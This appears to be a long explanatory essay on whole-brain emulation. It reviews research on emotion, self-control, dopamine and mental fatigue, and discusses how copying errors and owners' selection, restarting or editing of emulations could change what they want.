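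Body chemistry can also cause fear. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2013) studied three people with damage on both sides of the brain to the amygdala, a region important for fear. One of them showed no fear of snakes or haunted houses. Yet all three panicked when they breathed air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, whereas only three of 12 people without the damage did. If a body simulator held carbon dioxide fixed at too high a level, the emulation might feel as if it were suffocating, and breathing harder would bring no relief.

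The psychologist William James argued in 1884 that we feel afraid because our heart pounds, not the other way round. If he was right, an emulation without a beating heart would feel little fear. George Hohmann, a paralysed psychologist, tested the idea in 1966 by interviewing 25 men with spinal cord injuries. They reported less fear and anger than before their injuries, and one said his anger had lost its heat. The reduction was greater in men whose injuries were higher in the spine.

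Later work has mostly found a smaller change than Hohmann did. Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues (1988) found that people with spinal injuries still reported intense emotions. Hohmann's participants had to compare their feelings with possibly unreliable memories from before the injury. People with spinal injuries also keep some bodily feedback from the face, hormones and the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord.

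Pure autonomic failure is a better test in one respect, because it damages the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands, so patients' hearts don't race normally when something frightens them. Hugo Critchley and colleagues (2001) found only a subtle reduction in the emotions these patients reported. An emulation without those bodily reactions would probably still feel fear, though the fear might be milder or less physical.

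Facial feedback seems to matter even less. Gizmodo cites a 1988 experiment in which people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces a kind of smile. Seventeen laboratories repeated it in 2016 with nearly 1,900 people and found no clear effect. A larger project in 2022 found that copying a smile makes people slightly happier, but its results for the pen task were inconclusive.

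### Do bodily feelings guide decisions?

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks bodily reactions help people make decisions. According to his *somatic marker hypothesis*, the brain links a choice with the bodily state that followed it. When a similar choice comes up, part of that state returns, perhaps as a tight stomach, and steers the person away from a bad option. If he is right, an emulation with a crude body might make bad choices even if it could reason well.

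The main evidence comes from the *Iowa gambling task*, which Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. Players choose cards from four decks. In two decks, every card pays $100, but the losses in each ten cards total $1,250, for a net loss of $250. In the other two, every card pays $50 and the losses in each ten cards total $250, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players usually learn to prefer the decks with smaller payments. People with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes tend to keep choosing the losing decks.

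In 1997 the team reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly when about to choose from a losing deck, and to avoid such decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients with frontal damage did not sweat in advance. Damasio's group concluded that an unconscious bodily signal was guiding the healthy players.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) repeated the task with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well usually knew which decks were better, so they didn't need an unconscious signal. In the original task, the losing decks look good at first because the big losses come later. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) changed the order so that losses came early, patients with frontal damage played about as well as healthy people. The patients' problem may therefore have been difficulty changing their minds rather than the lack of a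 bodily warning.

The task has also shown no impairment in people with reduced bodily feedback. Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001) found that people with spinal injuries at the neck performed normally, and Hylton Heims and colleagues (2004) found the same in patients with pure autonomic failure.

Damasio also proposed an "as-if body loop", in which the brain represents a bodily reaction without the body producing it. That could explain why these people chose well, but it also makes the hypothesis much harder to test. If the brain does this, an emulation might go on using the markers that the original learned, even if its new body never produced a reaction such as a tight stomach.

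### Too little to sense

A low-quality body could also give an emulation too little sensation. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a person might adapt to a merely adequate virtual world, but would probably find it confining or unstimulating.

The best-known experiments on sensory deprivation took place at McGill University in the early 1950s. William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie in bed wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs, with breaks for meals and the toilet. Few lasted more than two or three days. They had trouble concentrating, did worse on some mental tests and often saw patterns or scenes that weren't there. John Zubek later kept volunteers almost motionless for up to a week but let them see and hear, and they also did worse on some tests.

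Expectation may explain part of this. Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe (1964) put volunteers in an ordinary room for four hours, without sensory deprivation. Beforehand, they gave some of the volunteers a medical interview, a frightening release form and a "panic button". That group showed more of the symptoms that researchers associated with sensory deprivation.

People can also adapt to losing nearly all movement. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 who rated their well-being, 47 said they were happy, though unhappy people may have been less likely to reply. Most people with the condition can still see, hear and feel, so their experience suggests that an emulation could cope with a body that barely moved if it had good senses and company.

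Boredom would be a problem even for a well-fed emulation with no pain. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014) left people alone in a room for 15 minutes with nothing to do except think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. They had all already felt the shock and said they would pay to avoid it, but 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once.

A fast emulation could suffer from a fault before anyone outside noticed it. At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation would experience nearly three days with nothing to see, hear or touch if the environment simulator stopped for four minutes while the brain emulator kept running. The exoself could prevent this by pausing the brain whenever its sensory signals stopped.

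## How does a brain hold back an impulse, and would a copy keep its self-control?

A copy could have the right levels of hunger, fear and sexual desire and still behave differently from the original, because people don't act on everything they want. How much someone drinks, spends or says aloud also depends on the brain systems that stop actions. Faults in those systems can be hard to notice. Some patients with frontal-lobe injuries talk and remember normally but can no longer manage their own lives.

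Self-control covers several abilities. A driver who starts to pull out, then brakes for a cyclist, has stopped a movement. A guest trying to drink less who turns down wine all evening has resisted a temptation, which doesn't require split-second timing. A student who revises every night for a month has kept to a plan, which requires remembering the goal and returning to it after each interruption. All of these involve the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, but neuroscientists best understand how the brain stops movements.

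### How the basal ganglia release and stop actions

The basal ganglia hold movement back by default. Their output neurons fire constantly and inhibit the thalamus, a structure in the middle of the brain that would otherwise excite the motor cortex. The cortex can change this output by three routes.

| Pathway | Route | Effect on movement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The cortex excites cells in the striatum, which inhibit the output neurons | Releases it |
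| Indirect | The cortex excites other striatal cells, which inhibit a region that normally keeps the subthalamic nucleus quiet. The subthalamic nucleus then excites the output neurons | Suppresses it |
| Hyperdirect | The cortex excites the subthalamic nucleus without going through the striatum | Suppresses it, and faster |

An ordinary movement probably uses all three pathways. According to *Elucidating information processing in primate basal ganglia circuitry*, the hyperdirect pathway first suppresses a wide range of movements, including the wanted one. The direct pathway then releases only the wanted movement, and the indirect pathway ends it by suppressing everything again. When researchers stimulate a monkey's motor cortex with a brief current, the effects of the three pathways reach the output neurons after roughly 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds, in that order.

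The hyperdirect pathway can also cancel a movement that has already begun. *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic* gives the example of someone who sees a spider while reaching for a cookie. The cortex excites the subthalamic nucleus, which strongly and broadly suppresses movement. The reach stops if this happens before the direct pathway has released it.

The subthalamic nucleus is about the size of a pea, but a small stroke there can make the arm and leg on the opposite side of the body fling about uncontrollably. The nucleus also seems to give people time to think. *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* describes a proposal that, when two responses compete, the hyperdirect pathway raises the amount of evidence the brain needs before it acts. Michael Frank and colleagues (2007) tested patients with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in the nucleus. With the current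 on, the patients no longer slowed down when choosing between two options of nearly equal value.

Two areas of the frontal lobes, the right inferior frontal gyrus (behind the right temple) and the presupplementary motor area (near the top of the head), appear to trigger stopping. Adam Aron and colleagues (2003) found that the more damage patients had to the right inferior frontal gyrus, the more slowly they stopped. But Adam Hampshire and colleagues (2010) found that this area also responds to important signals that don't call for stopping, so its role may be to detect the signal.

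Researchers also disagree about what each pathway does. *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic* questions whether the direct and indirect pathways work separately. In the "pause then cancel" account, the hyperdirect pathway briefly pauses all movement, and the slower indirect pathway then either cancels the movement or lets it continue. Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026), in *Has stopping stopped making sense?*, point out that recordings from muscles mostly suggest a single stopping mechanism. Builders of an emulation could copy these circuits without settling the dispute, but they would then find faults harder to repair.

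### The race between going and stopping

Psychologists measure stopping with the *stop-signal task*. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* describes a typical version, in which people press a left or right key to match an arrow on a screen. On about a quarter of trials, a signal not to press appears shortly after the arrow.

Gordon Logan and William Cowan explained the results in 1984 as a race. The arrow starts a "go" process and the signal starts a "stop" process, and whichever finishes first determines whether the person presses. Let G be the time the action takes, d the delay before the stop signal and S the time stopping takes. An action escapes if G is less than d + S. If action times follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

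share that escape = Φ((d + S − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value.

Suppose a person's action times average 450 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 100, the signal to stop comes at 230 milliseconds, and stopping takes 220. Stopping then finishes at 450 milliseconds, the average action time, so the person fails to stop half the actions. The next table shows what would happen if a copying error changed the average times.

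| Change in the copy | Average action time | Stopping time | Share that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 ms | 220 ms | 50% |
| Stopping slower by 100 ms | 450 ms | 320 ms | 84% |
| Actions faster by 100 ms | 350 ms | 220 ms | 84% |
| Both slower by 100 ms | 550 ms | 320 ms | 50% |

A copy that was slow at everything would therefore stop as reliably as the original, while one that was slow only at stopping would seem impulsive.

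Speeding up an emulation doesn't change how often it stops itself in time, as long as its surroundings speed up equally. If the emulation and its virtual world both run ten times faster, every time in the formula is a tenth as long and half the actions still escape. But signals from the outside world don't speed up. In the example, an emulation running ten times faster would finish its average action after 45 milliseconds of outside time, long before a signal at 230 milliseconds. If a human colleague shouted "don't send that", the message would already have gone, even though the emulation's self-control was no worse than the original's.

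Nobody can observe S directly, so researchers usually adjust the delay until half the actions escape, then subtract that delay from the median action time. In this example, S is 450 − 230 = 220 milliseconds. The method assumes that going and stopping don't affect each other. If they don't, the actions that escape should be the faster ones, averaging about 370 milliseconds here. Weber and colleagues report that escaped actions are sometimes no faster than ordinary ones, especially when the signal comes early. *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* argues that the two processes compete for the same mental resources, and *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* reports that the ease of recognising the go signal affects stopping.

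People also sometimes miss the signal, so the stop process never starts. If the person in the example missed a fifth of the signals, 60 percent of actions would escape (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). Researchers would have to give the signal earlier, at about 198 milliseconds, to bring the share back to half. The usual calculation would then give a stopping time of about 252 milliseconds, although the true time was still 220. Weber and colleagues cite evidence that children with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) have a normal typical stopping speed but more very slow stops, which suggests lapses of attention. If an emulation stopped badly, an engineer would need to know whether its stop process was slow or it had missed the signal.

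Recordings from muscles give a more direct measure. On some successful stops, the finger muscle begins to contract but relaxes before the key moves. In healthy young adults, it typically relaxes about 160 milliseconds after the stop signal. In an emulation that included the spinal cord, software could read the motor neurons directly. It could also show the stop process on trials when nothing reached the muscles, which muscle recordings can't show in people.

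### Stopping a hand and resisting a drink

A copy that passed the stop-signal task might still give in to temptation, because laboratory measures of self-control agree poorly with each other. Angela Duckworth and Margaret Kern (2011) combined 282 samples of people and found an average correlation of 0.15 between different tasks testing functions such as stopping and focusing attention. A correlation that size means two tasks share about 2 percent of their variation (0.15² ≈ 0.02). The tasks correlated at 0.10 with people's own ratings of their self-control.

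Part of the problem is that the tasks give different results when the same people repeat them. Weber and colleagues describe a recent study in which measures of stopping speed were consistent within a session but much less so between sessions. Unreliable measurement lowers a correlation according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If both were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of 0.30. That is still low, so unreliability probably doesn't explain everything.

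Questionnaires predict everyday behaviour somewhat better than tasks do. Ian Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) gave 522 people a large set of tasks and questionnaires. The questionnaires modestly predicted outcomes such as drinking and smoking, while the tasks predicted almost nothing.

Resisting temptation also seems to rely on another part of the prefrontal cortex, the left lateral area. Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) briefly disrupted this area with magnetic pulses, then offered people a choice between money now and more money later. People chose the immediate money more often than usual, though they found the rewards as attractive as before. Disrupting the right side had no such effect. So an error in a copy's left lateral prefrontal cortex could make it impatient without changing what it said it valued.

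### What a Parkinson's drug can do

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that make dopamine, and doctors often treat it with *dopamine agonists*, drugs that imitate dopamine at its receptors. Some patients who take them develop *impulse-control disorders*, in which they compulsively gamble, shop, eat or seek sex. These disorders can ruin people who had always been careful with money.

In the DOMINION study, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada and found at least one of these disorders in 17.1 percent of those taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 percent of those who weren't. A drug manufacturer supported the study, as NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes, but later research found similar rates. In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, Binck, Pauly and colleagues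 (2020) examined 470 patients in Luxembourg and found impulse-control problems in 15.4 percent of those on agonists and 6.9 percent of the rest.

These figures count only people who had a problem around the time of the interview, and many more develop one eventually. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 patients, many of them on agonists, and about 45 percent developed a disorder within five years, according to The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders*. The risk rose with the dose and the length of treatment, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the drugs. None of these studies assigned patients to a drug at random. But the link with dose, the recovery after stopping, and the same problems in people who take agonists for restless legs suggest that the drugs are a cause.

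The drugs may strengthen desires rather than weaken self-control, since dopamine is central to wanting. Daniel Claassen and colleagues (2015) found that patients with these disorders overcame impulsive movements at least as well as patients without them. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, concluded that impulsivity makes the disorders more severe but doesn't cause them. However, they tested patients only once, so their study is weak evidence about causes.

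The drugs may also distort learning. Dopamine neurons briefly fire less when something turns out worse than expected, and this dip probably helps people learn what to avoid. A drug that stimulates the receptors all the time could hide the dip, so a gambler would learn from wins but not from losses. In 2004 Frank and colleagues found that patients on dopamine drugs learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, while patients off the drugs did the reverse.

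In an emulation, setting the model's dopamine level or receptor sensitivity slightly too high could have the same effect as a permanent dose. The emulation would have all its memories and speak normally on the first day, but months later it might have a gambling habit that the original never had. Correcting the setting would not necessarily undo what it had learned.

### When objects seem to demand use

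Structural damage can also remove restraint. In 1983 the neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal-lobe damage who used whatever he put in front of them. When he gave them a jug and a glass, they poured water and drank it. One patient who was already wearing glasses put a second pair on over them. When asked why, the patients said they thought they were supposed to use the objects. Lhermitte called this *utilization behaviour*.

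The patients might have just been obliging, since a doctor who hands someone a glass seems to be asking them to use it. To test this, Tim Shallice and colleagues (1989) left objects lying around while they gave a patient unrelated tests. He still picked them up and used them, so politeness probably wasn't the whole explanation. Seeing a familiar object seems to prepare an action in healthy people too, but the frontal lobes normally stop it unless it suits the person's purpose.

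Frontal damage can be much harder to detect than this. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio (1985) described a man known as EVR, who had surgery for a tumour that had damaged the lower part of his frontal lobes. His memory was good and his intelligence scores were well above average, but he lost his job, put his savings into a bad business and went bankrupt, and he could spend hours deciding where to eat. If a copy had the same fault, interviewing it about its past would not reveal the problem.

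### Does self-control use up fuel?

Many people find it harder to turn down a drink or keep their temper after a long day. Psychologists have offered several explanations, which lead to different predictions about an emulation that has no metabolism.

The most famous is *ego depletion*, the idea that every act of self-control draws on one limited resource. Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term in 1998. In one experiment, they sat hungry students in front of radishes and fresh chocolate cookies and told some of them to eat only radishes. All the students then worked on unsolvable puzzles. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, and those allowed cookies after about 19. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the standard design that followed, in which one group does a task that needs self-control, another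 does an easier version, and both then take a second test of self-control.

In 2007 Matthew Gailliot, Baumeister and colleagues proposed that the resource was blood glucose. They reported that acts of self-control lowered it and that a sugary drink restored performance.

The amounts of energy make this unlikely. A brain uses about 0.28 kilocalories a minute. If ten minutes of self-control raised that by 5 percent, the brain would use an extra 0.14 kilocalories, a thousandth of the energy in a can of cola. Daniel Molden and colleagues (2012) also found that people performed better after rinsing their mouths with a sugar solution and spitting it out. The improvement came too fast for fuel to have reached the brain, which suggests that the taste affected their motivation.

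The evidence for ego depletion itself has also weakened. *The Role of Motivation, Glucose and Self-Control in the Antisaccade Task* counts about 80 studies in its favour, but journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, report that their earlier analysis of published studies found an effect size of d = 0.62, where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. When other researchers corrected for signs that small studies with negative results were missing, their estimate was close to zero.

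Groups of laboratories then repeated the experiments with plans they had registered in advance. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) found almost no effect. In *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), people first did the Stroop task, naming the ink colour of words such as "red" printed in green, and then had to look away from a target that suddenly appeared. The study found a small effect that was unlikely to be due to chance. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) gave each laboratory a choice of two procedures and found no clear effect.

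The last column of this table converts d into the chance that a random person from the tired group would do worse than a random person from the rested group, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. If there were no effect, the chance would be 50 percent.

| Evidence | Laboratories | People | d | Chance that the tired person does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published studies, uncorrected | many | many | 0.62 | 67% |
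| Replication, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Stroop replication, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Two-procedure replication, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 | 52% |

Englert and Bertrams objected that the largest replication hadn't settled the question. They have a point, because a study can test depletion only if its first task taxes self-control, and no independent measure shows whether it does. In the same replication, the effect was larger among participants who reported more fatigue. The first tasks in these experiments are also short, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of a whole day of hard work.

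### A day of hard thinking

In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) kept people working for six and a quarter hours. Letters appeared on a screen every 1.6 seconds. In one task, 24 people judged whether each letter matched the one three places earlier, while a control group of 16 compared it with the letter just before. After every 24 letters, about once a minute, participants also chose between a small reward that required little waiting or effort and €50 that they would have to wait or work for.

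Both groups kept getting more than 80 percent of the letters right and reported similar increases in fatigue. But their choices diverged as the group with the hard tasks increasingly took the smaller reward to avoid a delay, mental effort or physical effort. That group became no more cautious about lotteries, which involve risk but no waiting or work. Wiehler and colleagues concluded that hard mental work makes self-control harder to exert, and that people will still exert it when they know exactly what they'll earn, as they did in the letter tasks.

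They proposed that hard thinking is tiring because of glutamate, which most excitatory neurons use to send signals and which is toxic when too much of it collects outside cells. Brain scans at the end of the day showed more glutamate in the left lateral prefrontal cortex in the hard-task group than in the easy-task group, but no such difference in the visual cortex. The researchers suggested that glutamate builds up during hard thinking and that the brain limits further activity to keep it at a safe level.

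The evidence for that mechanism is weak. The gap between the groups came mainly from a fall in the easy group, which the team hadn't expected. People whose choices shifted more did not have a clearly larger rise in glutamate, though their choices correlated with a measure of how freely glutamate and a related chemical moved (r = 0.43). The team acknowledged that only an experiment that changed glutamate directly could show it was the cause.

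Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, showed that the glutamate couldn't have built up outside the cells in the amounts measured. The gap of about 10 percent corresponds to roughly 1 millimole per litre of tissue. The space between cells makes up about a fifth of the cortex, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be

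1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 millimoles per litre

The normal concentration there is about 0.003, and a few hundredths of a millimole can kill neurons within minutes. Möller suggested that the scans might reflect energy metabolism inside cells, or that the easy task became routine and needed less of it. He still thought it plausible that hard thinking exhausts some metabolic resource.

Another theory, which involves no chemical shortage, treats mental fatigue as the brain's estimate that some other activity has become more worthwhile. This would explain why tired people often perform better when they are paid more. Wiehler and colleagues object that people with burnout or depression are too tired to enjoy the activities that fatigue is supposed to free them for.

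### Would an emulation get tired of resisting?

The evidence is now strongly against the idea that blood glucose fuels self-control. If it did, an emulation with its glucose fixed at a healthy level would never run short of self-control, and one with its glucose fixed too low would always be short of it.

If self-control weakens because a by-product builds up in the prefrontal cortex, whether a copy's self-control would weaken in the same way depends on how much chemistry the builders include. A model of firing neurons with no chemical waste would not tire in this way, so it might turn down a drink as easily at midnight as in the morning. That would be an improvement for some purposes, but an error in a copy of someone who gives in at midnight. A model that included the build-up but not its removal would do much worse, because it would grow more impatient every day and sleep wouldn't help.

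If fatigue is an estimate of what else would be worth doing, the emulation would inherit fatigue along with the circuits that make the estimate, even if it had no metabolism. Builders could compare these explanations by giving an emulation Wiehler's day of tasks twice, once with the relevant chemistry switched on and once with it off. If its choices shifted equally in both runs, the chemistry would not be needed to explain the shift.

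### Which copying errors would affect restraint?

A longer signal delay in the hyperdirect pathway would probably do little harm. The signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross the pathway in monkeys, and even doubling that would raise the share of escaped actions in the worked example only from 50 to 54 percent. Weak connections to or from the subthalamic nucleus are more worrying, because the stop signal could take much longer to build up or sometimes fail. A scan that detected synapses but measured their strength poorly could easily cause this error.

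Wrong dopamine settings could make temptations stronger or keep a copy from learning from bad outcomes. Missing connections in the prefrontal cortex could leave it impatient or unable to keep to a plan. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, report that the reconstruction of a fly larva's brain appears to have missed some synapses. They worry mainly about lost memories, but the same kind of error could weaken restraint while leaving memories intact. They also warn that cheap, less detailed emulations could be prone to mental disorders, including ones that don't exist in nature.

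The simulation itself could disrupt a copy's self-control. Software calculates the brain's activity in small time steps, and Linssen and Koene note that overly long steps can make neurons fire together artificially. Parkinson's patients have too much synchronised firing in the subthalamic nucleus, which seems to contribute to their slowness, so a copy's stopping circuits might be sensitive to this error. Engineers could check by halving the time step and seeing whether the emulation's ability to stop an action changed.

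Small errors of these kinds could have no apparent effect on memory or speech. Larger errors would probably affect speech, because the basal ganglia help control it too. Parkinson's disease often makes the voice quiet, and stimulating the subthalamic nucleus can slur speech.

### How to test a copy's self-control

Linssen and Koene propose giving the original person and the emulation the same large set of tests. The aim is for the two sets of results to match, so a copy of an impulsive person should be impulsive. Their examples include the Stroop task, a planning puzzle called the Tower of London, and a questionnaire about everyday organisation and self-regulation. But measures of self-control correlate only weakly with each other, so builders would need separate tests of stopping an action, resisting temptation and planning.

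Stopping is the easiest to test. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) sets out how 45 researchers agreed to run the stop-signal task. If a person fails to stop on about half of 100 stop signals, the measured failure rate is accurate to within about five percentage points, or about 12 milliseconds of stopping time in the worked example. One session would therefore detect a slowing of 100 milliseconds in the copy but could easily miss one of 10. Since people's results vary from day to day, the original would have to take the test on many days before the scan to establish a normal range.

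The emulation would be easier to measure. Builders could reload the same saved state repeatedly, changing only when the stop signal appeared, until they found the moment after which the emulation could no longer stop the action. They could then check whether the signal had reached the subthalamic nucleus too late or not at all.

To test its resistance to temptation, the emulation could repeat the original's choices between money now and more money later, both when fresh and after a full day's work. The money would need to be real to the emulation. Builders should turn off any outside safeguards, such as a spending limit in the exoself, or they might credit the emulated brain with restraint that came from those safeguards.

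Planning needs a less orderly test, like the one Shallice and Paul Burgess (1991) gave three patients with frontal-lobe injuries. They sent the patients to a shopping street with a list of errands and a few rules, such as not entering a shop except to buy something. The patients did well on intelligence tests, but they broke rules and left errands unfinished far more often than healthy people did. An environment simulator could easily provide a street like this. It could also include a jug and a glass on a table, so that researchers could test whether the emulation would pour itself a drink it didn't want.

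Builders would have trouble deciding when to test. Linssen and Koene suggest testing straight after the upload, because the new life could itself change a person's needs and goals. But an error that acts like a dopamine agonist might take months to show. Later tests would have to allow for changes in circumstances, perhaps by running a second copy with a corrected dopamine setting in the same surroundings. The original's family and friends could also help, since a spouse may notice a new gambling habit that tests of memory or speech would not detect. In Duckworth and Kern's analysis, different people's ratings of the same person's self-control agreed far better than different laboratory tasks did.

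## How would copying, selection and editing change what emulations want?

A copying error would change an emulation's motives by accident, but its owners could also shape them deliberately by choosing whose brain to copy, restarting the copy whenever its mood or loyalty slipped, or editing it. Choosing a brain can only give the emulation motives that some person already has, and restarting keeps those motives from changing with experience. Editing could produce desires that no human has ever had, but it would be much harder to do well.

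### Whose brains would employers copy?

An employer who can copy the best worker for a job a million times has little reason to copy the second best. Hanson told Horgan that most emulations would therefore descend from "a few hundred humans", the most productive ones in the new economy. In the summary of his book, he puts the number at about 1,000 and compares them to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects the emulations to be smart, conscientious, agreeable and calm, usually married and religious, and to work perhaps 12 hours a day.

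Even selection this severe would leave most of their motives ordinary. Suppose employers pick the most productive 800 of 8 billion people, and productivity follows a bell curve. Those chosen would average about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean. If a trait has a correlation of r with productivity, then

average shift in the trait = r × 5.4 standard deviations

Conscientiousness has a correlation of roughly 0.2 with job performance, which gives a shift of about 1.1. The average emulation would be more conscientious than about 86 percent of people, so more than a billion people alive today would match it. If employers selected directly for obedience instead, the whole 5.4 would apply to obedience. (Real traits may not follow a bell curve that far out.)

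Caplan thinks owners would select for obedience. He asks on Econlib why they wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. Caplan (2016) argues that most people, and therefore most legal systems, would not see emulations as human. Owners would then have only one self-interested reason not to enslave them, which is that slaves can hide their abilities. Owners could get round this by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives to excel, then demanding the same performance from all the others.

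Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that workers have varied a great deal in how much they submit while remaining recognisably human. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. He thinks the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive now, whom nobody motivates by threats. Commenting on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey raises a practical problem with close control. If an owner checked once a day on an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person, nearly three years would pass for the emulation between checks.

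According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan also told Hanson that the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard theory predicts this. He is right. Which people get emulated probably depends on the job. An owner can easily check routine work and may prefer docile copies for it, but negotiating or inventing requires initiative.

### Groups of copies with one goal

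Copies of one person might cooperate more closely than any family. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. They would usually do this by accepting deletion. For a short job, the group would copy a member from a state saved at peak alertness, then delete the copy once the job was done.

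This would save a lot of computing. An emulation that works 12 hours a day and rests for 12 needs two hours of computing for every hour of work, while a copy that exists only to work needs one. Shulman expects wages to fall until they barely cover the rent on the hardware. If the price of an hour's work fell to what a superorganism paid for an hour of computing, an emulation that insisted on 12 hours of rest a day would earn half what it cost to run.

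Some people already hold views that might let them accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Almost as many thought the person dies. Someone who expected to survive might consider deleting a day-old copy no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. The group could test its members' loyalty in staged situations and delete each copy before its values drifted.

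Hanson doubts that loyalty would be so easy to produce. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that a mind's values may not be a small, separate part that a group can copy into every member. If values are tied to the rest of the mind, they will change as copies adapt to different jobs, and correcting them could take a lot of work. Biological and cultural evolution have long favoured loyal team members, so pushing loyalty further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He thinks ordinary contracts could secure most of the gains. This objection is strong against a superorganism the size of a nation, but weaker against a team of copies that each exist for an hour, because they have little time to diverge.

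### Restarting from a good morning

Copies that exist for an hour would never get tired. In Daan, Beersma and Borbély's model, a copy that starts with a rested person's sleep pressure of 0.09 and runs for an hour reaches only

1 − (1 − 0.09)e^(−1/18.2) ≈ 0.14

The next copy starts at 0.09 again. A series of copies could work around the clock for years without any of them feeling sleepy, even if the software modelled sleepiness perfectly. Restarting would also prevent the growing impatience that Wiehler and colleagues found in people after hours of hard mental work.

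An emulation that restarts from the same saved state every morning would also stop forming habits. Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010) asked volunteers to repeat a new behaviour every day, such as eating fruit with lunch. They estimated that the behaviour took a median of 66 days to become nearly as automatic as it would ever be. The emulation would lose each day's repetition when it restarted. It would also keep any habit or craving it had when its owners saved it, so if it wanted a cigarette at that moment, every copy would begin work wanting one.

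An emulation learns from its mistakes only if it keeps their effects. A common model of learning moves the expected value V of a choice part of the way towards each result r:

new V = V + α(r − V)

Suppose an emulation expects to gain 10 from a risky deal that always loses 5, and α is 0.2. After five losses, V falls just below zero and the emulation stops making the deal. If its owners restore it to that morning's state after each loss, V goes back to 10 and the emulation makes the deal every time. A rival could exploit this by trying different tricks on successive copies until it found one that worked, then using that trick on all the rest.

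The owners could leave each new copy a note about the loss, but the copy would not feel the regret and so might not learn as well from it. Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2004) had people choose between two gambles and then showed them what the other would have paid. Healthy people felt regret and learned to make choices that avoided it, while patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes reported no regret and did not learn to choose this way. The owners could instead save a new state after the lesson, as Shulman suggests for jobs that require learning. But that state would also preserve everything else the emulation had picked up that day, including any resentment towards its owners.

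### Why access to every synapse isn't enough

Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* quotes the writer Scott Alexander's prediction that emulations would end up "lobotomized and drugged" until they were effectively inhuman. Owners could damage an emulation's desires, but changing one desire while keeping the emulation useful as a worker would require knowledge that emulating a brain doesn't provide.

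The main attraction of emulation is that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it. Hanson told Horgan that engineers need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the whole arrangement works. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and software could display the strength of every one in the model, but not which ones make the emulation want a promotion. Those synapses probably also contribute to other desires, memories and skills.

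Some desires would be easier to find in the brain than others. To reduce hunger, an editor could look for the AgRP neurons in an emulation's hypothalamus and make them less active. Nobody has found a similar group of cells for ambition or loyalty.

Editors might also learn by experiment. Tom West, a reader commenting on Caplan's Econlib review, couldn't imagine researchers emulating brains without learning to manipulate them in almost every way, since they would have unlimited copies to experiment on. He suggested that owners would keep the intellect and remove self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain whose removal would eliminate self-awareness and leave the rest working.

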